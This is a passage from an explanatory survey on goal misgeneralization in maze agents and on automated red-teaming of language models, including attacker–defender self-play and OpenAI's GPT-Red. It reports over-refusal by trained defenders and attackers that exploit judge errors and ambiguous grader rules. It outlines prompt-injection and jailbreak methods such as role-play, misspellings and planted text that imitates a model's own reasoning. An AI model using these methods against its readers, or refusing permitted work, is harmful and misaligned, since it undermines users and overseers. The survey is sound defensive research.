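However, the main results are averages over 256 random distinguishing levels, so they do not measure the largest regret. For Cheese in the Corner, the study also tested one agent from each setup in 122 versions of the same maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still failed to reach it in certain positions.

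### Training time and the pull of the dish

The adversarial methods used more computation because the program also played levels just to score them. An adversarial run in either cheese environment took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for uniform training. To check whether this mattered, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued uniform training in Cheese on a Dish to 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the usual length. At $a = 0.001$, the agents gradually learned the right goal. At lower shares, they still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the adversarial methods.

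So the extra computation does not explain the advantage in Cheese on a Dish. The check used only three training runs per setup, and no similar check was done for the other two environments, where uniform training needed a larger share of distinguishing levels.

The thresholds also depend on how easily the agent can learn the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, to make the dish more attractive. When the input contained each position only once, even uniform training was fairly robust at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made uniform training much more likely to fail but had little effect on replay and ACCEL. The 1% threshold therefore reflects this input as much as the rarity of the levels, and a designer can't infer from it what share would be safe in another environment. CoinRun, where 2%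 was enough, differs from the grid worlds in many other ways.

No one yet seems to have independently replicated these experiments. Elliott and colleagues studied how the corner goal develops but did not compare training methods, and Brown and Young trained their agents without an adversary.

### When the adversary underestimates what is possible

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the realistic regret estimate did worse than uniform training. The estimate uses the best return the agent has achieved so far, and an agent that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to open all three chests by chance. The following numbers are invented and ignore discounting.

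| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An adversary using these regret estimates picks the common level, although the true regret is four times as high in the level that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. ACCEL then fills its buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels, which may be why it did even worse than replay here. ACCEL was robust when regret was calculated from the exact best returns.

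Estimates from the agent's own value predictions could be worse, because those predictions can reflect the wrong goal too. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent predicted a much higher return near the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no significant difference to the prediction. When the coin is elsewhere, such an agent predicts a high return as it approaches the end and then receives none. Positive value loss mostly ignores outcomes that are worse than predicted, so it could give a low score to the levels that reveal the wrong goal. This is an inference from how the score works, not an experimental result.

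Learnability might also miss these levels, because it is 0 wherever the mouse never reaches the cheese. It might still work if the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one has studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

Adversaries that minimize return failed in tests. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of $a$, compared with about 18% of the levels from the generator for common levels. The resulting agents did badly even in common levels.

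### What training has to supply

At $a = 0$, replay has no distinguishing levels to repeat, and edits that leave the cheese in the corner cannot create any. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the trained agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

ACCEL succeeded at $a = 0$ only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random position. It then filled its buffer with these levels under both regret estimates. But designers who allow these edits have already decided that the cheese's position should vary, and they could have put the same variation into the random generator. Uniform training on distinguishing levels alone also teaches the right goal. The adversary is most useful when distinguishing levels are possible but rare and nobody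 knows which ones they are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training setup can produce levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, although designers don't need to know the proxy goal or recognize those levels. They argue that simulators and learned world models often make this assumption realistic. Where it isn't, the agent may need another safeguard, such as asking an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

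The other assumption is that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose the designers had written the reward as "reach the top-left tile" because the cheese is there in the common levels. In those levels, this would be the same as rewarding the mouse for finding the cheese. In the rare levels, where the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that went to the corner would have zero regret under this reward, so the adversary would not be rewarded for choosing those levels.

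Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable systems should make better adversaries. But a better adversary does not correct a reward that is wrong in the high-regret levels it finds. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there, instead of trusting the written reward.

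## Automated red-teaming as a source of training data

A language model can also respond well to almost every input and fail on a rare one. Developers look for such failures by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system before outsiders do. In automated red-teaming, a model or search program called the attacker writes inputs for the model being tested, called the defender. If developers then train the defender on the inputs the attacker finds, the curriculum targets the defender's failures, as in the maze experiments.

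### From mazes to prompts

Most parts of the earlier setup have an obvious counterpart.

| Maze experiments | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Level | A prompt, or an agent's task with text planted in something it reads |
| Policy | The defender |
| Adversary | The attacker |
| Return | A judge's verdict on the defender's response |
| Uniform randomization | Prompts sampled without regard to where the defender fails |

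The judge is usually another model. Agents that use tools such as a browser can be attacked through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page.

The level space has no real counterpart in red-teaming. A maze generator defines exactly which mazes are possible, but nobody can list the prompts that a user might write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. So "uniform" has no natural meaning here. Random prompts have to come from some language model or collection of messages, in which some topics are already more common than others.

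A program also can't calculate the best achievable return for a prompt, as it can for a maze by searching for the shortest path. A judge or a written rubric has to decide what the best response would be. Harmful requests are simpler in one respect, because the defender can always refuse. No level is therefore unsolvable, and an attacker that minimizes the safety score also maximizes regret. But a defender that refuses everything has no regret on any attack, so its training also needs prompts that it would be wrong to refuse.

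### A chatbot and half a million questions

People wrote the first large collections of attacks, including the 38,961 released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, to write attacks against a chatbot built on the same model.

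At first, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. This is close to random sampling because the chatbot's failures did not influence the questions. A smaller model trained to recognize offensive language flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the judge rated the chatbot's reply as more offensive. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, more than ten times the earlier rate. But most of the questions tested the same weakness. The chatbot responded badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training had pushed the attacker towards that question, so 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

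Automated and human attacks also exposed partly different failures. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an existing dataset of conversations with human adversaries. Perez and colleagues suggested fixes, such as removing an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in the training data, but did not retrain the chatbot.

### Retraining on the results

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, completed the loop. Their defender was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. The attacker started from the same model and about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people. Each round had five steps:

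1. The attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had succeeded before.
2. The defender answered them.
3. Two reward models, which predict human preferences, scored each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. The program added prompts with unsafe answers to the attacker's training data, and answers that scored well on both measures to the defender's. It discarded the rest.
5. Both models trained on their new data before the next round.

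The table shows the share of answers that the safety model rated as unsafe.

| Stage | Fixed test of human-written attacks | Attacker's new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 31.4% | – |
| Round 1 | 15.4% | 29.7% |
| Round 2 | 10.1% | 31.9% |
| Round 3 | 5.9% | 20.3% |
| Round 4 | 4.8% | 10.2% |

In round 2, the defender improved on the fixed test, but the attacker's success rate rose slightly. New attacks can therefore expose weaknesses that a fixed test understates. By round 4, few attacks succeeded and Ge and colleagues had trouble collecting enough data for another round, so they stopped. They suspect that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop.

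Under this selection rule, the defender learns from attacks that it answered well, so an attack that always succeeds gives it no good answer to copy. PAIRED's protagonist had a similar difficulty in CarRacing, where it kept getting tracks it could not learn to drive. Ge and colleagues eased the defender's problem in the first round by adding a safety instruction before some prompts, which produced better answers, and in the last round by sampling several answers per prompt. Later methods often have a stronger model write the good responses.

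Developers may also filter the attacker's goals before the loop starts. For example, *MTSA* (2025), a method for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, kept 2,073 of the 3,740 attack goals it took from existing datasets.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 90% of the time and attacks with misspellings 60%. An attacker rewarded only for success does best by always using role play. Even if both worked equally well, the attacker would gain nothing from using both, and training would reinforce whichever it found first.

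Perez and colleagues limited this with a penalty for moving too far from the attacker's original way of writing. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that a stronger penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective. They added two other terms, so that the attacker maximizes the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

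Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the defender's response, and $R$ is the judge's score for harm. The second term is the old penalty, which measures how far the attacker $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_{ref}$. The third term rewards randomness. Each $B_i$ rewards novelty in either wording or meaning, compared with all the prompts the attacker has already written. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts.

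Suppose that every role-play prompt lowers the reward for each later one by 0.05. After seven, another role-play attack earns 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 on average. A first attack with misspellings earns 0.6, so the attacker now does better by switching.

In tests on three small models, novelty rewards made the successful prompts more varied without reducing the success rate, which rose on two of the models. Randomness alone helped much less. An attacker that chooses its words more randomly can still return to an old idea, whereas novelty rewards use a record of what it has tried. However, their weights need tuning so that novelty does not outweigh success. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues.

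### An archive with one place for each kind of attack

Another remedy is to make attacks compete only with others of the same kind. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an archive has nine cells, one for each combination of three topics and three styles, and the table shows how many of ten attempts succeed in each.

| | Role play | Misspellings | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9 | 6 | 1 |
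| Violence | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose there are nine kinds of attack. One attacker makes all 90 attempts with a single kind, which combines fraud and role play, while another makes ten attempts with each kind. Training then removes the weakness to every kind of attack that succeeded, and to no others. Before training, an even mix of the nine kinds succeeds 33% of the time.

| Attacker | Success rate | Cells with a successful attack | Success rate of the even mix after training |
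|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its best attack | 90% | 1 of 9 | 23% |
| Spreads its attempts | 33% | 7 of 9 | 0% |

The attacker with the much lower success rate produces the better training data in this example. In real training, a repair in one cell can carry over to others and may be incomplete, but the example still shows why a high success rate is a poor measure of the training data's quality.

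*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) built an archive of this kind with ten topics and ten styles. Its co-authors Jiang, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel had worked on the replay and editing methods for mazes, which it clearly resembles. In each step, the program takes a stored prompt and chooses a different cell, favouring cells with weak attacks. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new topic and style. The defender answers, and a judge compares the response with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The more effective prompt stays in the archive.

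After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded against two Llama chat models, and 98% against two less robust models. Rewriting stored prompts across cells worked better than rewriting them only within their own cells or writing new ones from scratch. An attack found for one topic often needed only small changes to work for another.

A full archive can still contain the same weakness many times. Samvelyan and colleagues normally rejected rewritten prompts that were too similar to their parents. When they removed this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of word overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had copied its most effective prompts into many cells with little change. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell, so a cell can hold more than one kind of attack.

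An archive also covers only the features its designers chose as axes. One built from single messages in English cannot show how the defender behaves in a long conversation in another language. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in the usual single-message English tests. Uniform randomization in robotics had the same limit, since it helped only along the dimensions people had thought to vary.

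### Attackers for goals they have not seen

A language model can also supply the variety by writing the attacker's goals. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that pairs each generated goal with an instruction for the attacker and criteria for judging success. One example asks for planted text that would make an AI encourage its user to exercise every day. The goal is harmless, but checking whether the model obeyed the planted text is easy. The attacker makes several attempts in sequence and earns extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

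*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker model can learn to pursue goals that were not in its training. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small safety-trained model. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for the judge. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a readable attack that failed, and −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack.

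On familiar goals, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% before training to 85% after. On new goals, it rose from 21% to 29% for the version that Padmakumar and colleagues selected as best, and to 38% for another version. They measured success on new goals with detectors the attacker had not trained against, taken from the open-source testing tool garak. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier, perhaps because the attacker was specializing in the familiar ones. On other new goals, no attack succeeded because the generated instructions had drifted from the original goal.

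The trained model had many generated goals and disguises to work with, but its successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse.

Perez, Hong, Padmakumar and their colleagues all trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker did not have to adapt to a changing opponent, as PAIRED's adversary did, but its attacks were suited to that one defender. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts developed against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time against that model and 1% of the time against Llama 2-chat 7B. On average across models, transferred prompts kept about half their success rate. Stored attacks can therefore miss the defender's failures once it has changed, which is one reason to train the attacker and defender together.

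### What fine-tuned defenders can resist

Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B in 15 archives. A larger model wrote safe refusals for the prompts in 12 of the archives, and the researchers trained the 7B model on these prompts and refusals. They used the other three archives to test it.

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) instead started from descriptions of people, such as an engineer or a pharmacist. Its attacker wrote a harmful request from each person's point of view. A verifier then predicted how many of six small models the prompt would defeat, without running those models. Like a regret estimate, this score takes little compute and can be used to choose training data. Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, one of the six models, on 2,000 high-scoring prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o, plus 7,000 ordinary instructions.

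| Training data | Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | New search against the trained defender | 92% | 39% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Attacks from another method, PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| AutoRed | AutoRed's hardest prompts | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| AutoRed | Outside method that rewrites and nests requests | 44.6% | 19.4% |
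| AutoRed | Outside method that encodes requests | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| AutoRed | Human-written prompts | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Both defenders became almost immune to attacks like the ones they had trained on, and some of this resistance carried over to other methods, but not reliably. The first two rows give the most informative comparison. Only about one prompt in 300 from the held-out archives still succeeded, but the search that produced those prompts had targeted the old defender. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the same search against the new defender, it found working attacks for about 39 of the 100 cells, which is a large improvement on 92 but still far above the 0.3% success rate of the held-out prompts.

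Neither study shows that targeted prompts are better training data than random ones, because neither trained a second defender on an equal number of randomly sampled or human-written prompts. Ge and colleagues came closer to this comparison by trying different attackers in their loop. An attacker that was given examples but kept fixed weights found the fewest failures and left the defender least safe. Attacks that append an optimized string of characters were the most successful in the first round, but they lost their effect after one round of safety training and improved the defender only moderately on ordinary text.

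These results favour an attacker that adapts to the defender, but the attackers produced different amounts of data, and the best one produced more data than a close variant of it. Ge and colleagues' defender remained less safe than Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had intensive human red-teaming. Human raters found violations in 8.0% of the defender's answers and 4.2% of Llama 2-Chat's. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether people or programs write better attacks. A fair test would change only the source of the attacks, keep the number of prompts, the source of the good responses and the ordinary training data the same, and then run a new search against each defender.

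### When the judge is wrong

The attacker and the defender both learn from the judge's verdicts, so its errors enter the training data. As the defender improves, false positives make up a larger share of the responses the judge flags. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If the share of the defender's responses that are harmful falls from 10% to 1%, the proportion of flagged responses that are actually harmless rises from about 23% to 77%.

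| Responses that are harmful | Responses that the judge flags | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |

In the last row, 97% of the supposed failures are mistakes by the judge. This calculation assumes the attacker does not look for those mistakes, but a trained attacker gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for fooling the defender.

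Something like this may have happened in Hong and colleagues' experiment with a Llama 2 chat model. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses, but several of the published examples look harmless. In one, the response is that a child cannot do anything for a parent, which is silly rather than toxic, but the judge assigned it an 85% probability of toxicity. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they applied their method to cybersecurity. The automatic judge classified every prompt as a success, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%.

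Ge and colleagues used the same safety model to select training data and to measure the results. On their own test, the violation rate fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the safety model. Human raters found a clear but much smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The defender may have learned to produce responses that the safety model wrongly rates as safe. However, the safety model also gave lower violation rates than human raters did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were not trained in this loop, so at least part of the gap probably comes from errors that the training didn't cause.

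Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. When Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 prompts and responses, people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. The researchers also preferred judges that compare two responses over judges that give a score, because once an attacker reaches the top of a fixed scale, there is no higher score to give a better attack.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that the form of the reward also mattered. When they trained an attacker on a single goal and rewarded it directly with a garak detector, it more often learned simple tricks that set off the detector. They saw little of this when they used many goals and a separate rubric for each.

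False negatives are harder to notice. If the judge misses a type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for finding it, and the defender gets no training against it. The regret estimates for mazes similarly missed levels that the agent always failed. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging a response, but this produces more false alarms for people to check.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

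When the judge flags a harmless response, the defender learns to avoid it. Over many rounds, this can produce over-refusal, where the defender turns down requests that it should answer. Even a perfect judge of safety would not prevent this, because it would rate every refusal as safe.

Ge and colleagues use a helpfulness score as one safeguard against training on safe but unhelpful answers. When the defender was asked what people who want to avoid taxes might ask an accountant, it explained that evasion is illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save on taxes. This answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it became training data. A curt refusal to write an insulting tweet also scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, and the program discarded it.

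Another safeguard is to mix in ordinary prompts with helpful answers. Diao and colleagues used 3.5 ordinary prompts for every attack, and Ge and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 2-Chat used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data. Samvelyan and colleagues used no ordinary prompts, and their defender's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513, which they expect mixing in helpful examples would reverse. Diao and colleagues' defender dropped from 7.2 to 7.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability. In Ge and colleagues' loop, helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower after round 4 than after round 1 on their own test, and almost unchanged on an outside one.

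These losses are small, but the tests may leave out the prompts most likely to cause over-refusal. For example, Ge and colleagues asked the people who wrote their helpfulness test to avoid anything adversarial. A defender could score well on that test and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

If every dangerous-sounding prompt in training calls for a refusal, a model earns the same reward for refusing what sounds dangerous as for refusing what is dangerous. Only harmless prompts that sound dangerous can make the rewards differ. An attacker model rewarded for eliciting unsafe responses gains nothing by writing such prompts, so developers have to add these prompts themselves or reward a second attacker for finding needless refusals.

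## Training attacker and defender models together

An attacker that trains against a fixed defender can keep using whatever worked first. If the defender is learning too, each successful attack gradually stops working, so the attacker moves on to new ones even without a reward for novelty. In the earlier example, role-play attacks succeed 90% of the time and misspellings 60%, so the attacker uses role play until the defender learns to resist it. Once role play succeeds only 10% of the time, misspellings succeed more often, so the attacker switches to them and the defender starts to train against them.

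Once the attacker switches away from role play, the defender no longer trains against it and may forget how to resist it, so the two models could end up repeating the same attacks and defenses. The attacker's success rate also becomes hard to interpret, because it falls both when the defender improves and when the attacker gets worse.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model as both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look dangerous. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. The model reasons before writing in each role, but only the final text is passed to the other role. A judge model then classifies whether the prompt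 was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.

The defender gains or loses one amount for harm and another based on whether it refuses or answers appropriately. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. This table sets both amounts to 1.

| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
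| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

The attacker scores 0 instead of −2 when the defender refuses a harmless request, so training pushes it to find needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also earns a bonus if its rewritten prompt stays in the same category as the original, which keeps both harmful and harmless prompts in the defender's training.

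The penalty for harm has to be the larger of the two amounts, as the last row shows. If they are equal, the defender is penalized no more for a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless than for a needless refusal. Such prompts are a real risk because the attacker is trained to make harmful requests look innocent.

### What the safety theorem allows

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They prove this for a simpler reward of −1 for a harmful response, 0 for a plain refusal, and up to 1 for a safe and useful answer.

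To prove this, suppose the defender responds harmfully to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at an equilibrium the defender's average score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium. Like the ceiling on regret in the maze game, the argument covers prompts that the attacker never sends.

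A defender that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem. Suppose refusal is the best response to some request, and the attacker sends only that request. The attacker cannot do better with any other prompt, and the defender cannot do better than refusing this one, so they are at an equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, whereas language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the equilibrium score is 0, and the defender answers another prompt harmfully half the time and perfectly the other half. Its average score on that prompt is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending it and the defender never trains on it. This example, which is not in the paper, is consistent with an equilibrium even though half the responses to that prompt are harmful.

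Liu and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. They interpret the bonuses for format and for keeping the original category as limits on what each player may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers who stay within those limits. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge.

### An attacker that gains nothing from gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues object to both main features of Self-RedTeam. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They also argue that the attacker's task is too easy when its reward is the exact opposite of the defender's. The attacker could win just by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good response to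 a harmful request.

AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a request as the wrong kind.

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to avoid the request |

The judge compares responses instead of scoring them, because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at giving consistent scores. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each of them twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, and the defender learns to prefer it. The judge then compares the two prompts using only these better answers, so a prompt does not win just because the defender answered it badly once.

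Paulus and colleagues claim that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Training penalizes each model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the defender could adjust its response to every prompt separately, this penalty would give it exactly one best way to answer each prompt. The attacker would then have exactly one best strategy against that defender.

A neural network cannot adjust each response separately, because learning about one prompt changes how it responds to others. The claim also rests on the unstated assumption that the defender can tell which request is behind a prompt. A question about picking locks could come from a locksmith or a burglar, and the best answer depends on how often the attacker disguises each request as that question. Look-alike mazes caused the same problem for minimax regret. Even if the equilibrium is unique, the claim doesn't limit how harmful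 the defender's responses can be at that equilibrium.

In tests with fixed adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, AdvGame reduced the share of harmful responses from 69.6% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.6% to 6.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the Llama model's compliance with harmless prompts that looked adversarial fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while the Qwen model still complied with 94.4%. On another test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's compliance rose slightly.

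### Training the judge as well

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. The defender receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful answer, similar to the reward in Liu and colleagues' theorem. The attacker receives a reward for succeeding against several models and a penalty for repeating itself. The judge trains on the resulting prompts and responses, which other models label by majority vote.

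Training the judge on new attacks could help it handle responses unlike any in its earlier training data. But if most of the voting models make the same mistake, the judge will learn to make it too.

After ten rounds, attacks from the JailbreakBench test succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter defender 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%. The defender's scores on general reasoning tests hardly changed. Over 16 rounds, an attacker of the same size increased its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 22% to 68%.

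The judge's accuracy rose steadily on a test of 3,000 examples. However, Tan and colleagues kept only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that a judge is most likely to get wrong.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. Each round of training has six steps:

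1. The program chooses a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as the text of one email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
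4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
6. Both models learn from the result.

Most of the tasks, including web browsing, handling email and writing code, come from OpenAI's ordinary training. Because the defender still has to finish the task, it cannot do well by ignoring everything it reads.

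In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override instructions. Later, it found a more complex attack, planting text that imitates the defender's earlier reasoning. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Choquette-Choo compares this attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

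Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever version of the defender they faced. The defender's resistance to attacks it had not been trained on also rose almost steadily, so the two models did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies.

### What GPT-Red may edit

An attacker with full control over the defender's surroundings could make any task impossible, as the adversary did when it walled off the goal in a maze. Wallace and colleagues therefore let GPT-Red change only one tool response or a limited set of files. For example, it can edit one search result, but not the search tool or the user's instruction files. Some tasks also restrict the length or format of the attack.

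GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it will replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes receives a full record of the defender's actions, including the probabilities of the defender's words. Few outside attackers would have that much information, so GPT-Red is a strong attacker within the part of the task it is allowed to edit.

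Ordinary programs and language models check the attacks. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts the defender needs for its task. In training on harmful requests, the checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly write. They also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

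The checks do not catch every trick, and attackers often learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one example, the defender's instructions banned unusual symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although the rule was probably meant to ban things like emojis.

### Why one defender is not enough

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders with different strengths made this less effective. Suppose there are three defenders, each resistant to a different one of three kinds of attack. An attacker that always uses the same kind succeeds against two of them, while one that first identifies which defender it is facing can beat all three.

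In one GPT-Red experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each model. Tan and colleagues also use several defenders, but their reward adds up each prompt's results against all of them. This favours attacks that work on every model, while GPT-Red's training favours attacks that exploit a particular model's weakness.

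Letting the defender learn also seems to help. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone worked mainly against the defender they had trained against and were more likely to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern. One tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks when the defender stayed fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

### Do learning attackers produce safer defenders?

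Liu and colleagues compared a learning attacker with a fixed source of prompts, as did Paulus and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of adversarial prompts. The results for Liu and colleagues come from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and those for Paulus and colleagues come from the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Test prompts | Liu: fixed prompts | Liu: self-play | Paulus: fixed attacker | Paulus: learning attacker |
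|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 10.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

The learning attacker produced a safer defender in five of the six comparisons, though the gain was small on HarmBench. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the fixed prompts seem to have been plain requests, so part of the benefit may come from having adversarial prompts at all. The models in these runs also trained on ordinary conversations. Without that training, self-play led on all three tests and by a wider margin, but both versions became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

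Paulus and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because both attackers rewrote requests. The fixed attacker learned only to produce the right format. But other parts of the method mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, and to 49.5% when the current models generated the training examples instead of versions averaged over recent updates.

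The closest test of adaptive against fixed attacks comes from Wallace and colleagues, who trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | How it adapts to the defender |
|---|---|
| Language model with instructions only | It does not |
| The same approach, with access to the defender | It tests and revises each attack |
| Self-play attacker | It also learns from earlier attacks |

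An attacker model with fixed instructions is roughly the counterpart of uniform randomization. Training against the self-play attacker produced the defender that improved fastest and ended up most resistant to direct prompt injections outside its training. In a direct injection, the attack is in a message to the model rather than in something it reads during a task.

This supports targeting the defender's failures, but most of the direct-injection benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues describe contain attacks from similarly trained attackers, which may favour a defender that practised against one. Training the attacker also takes extra computation, which a fixed attacker could use to write more prompts.

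### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, a production model, on attacks generated by GPT-Red as well as on many other tasks. The tests cover attacks from quite different sources.

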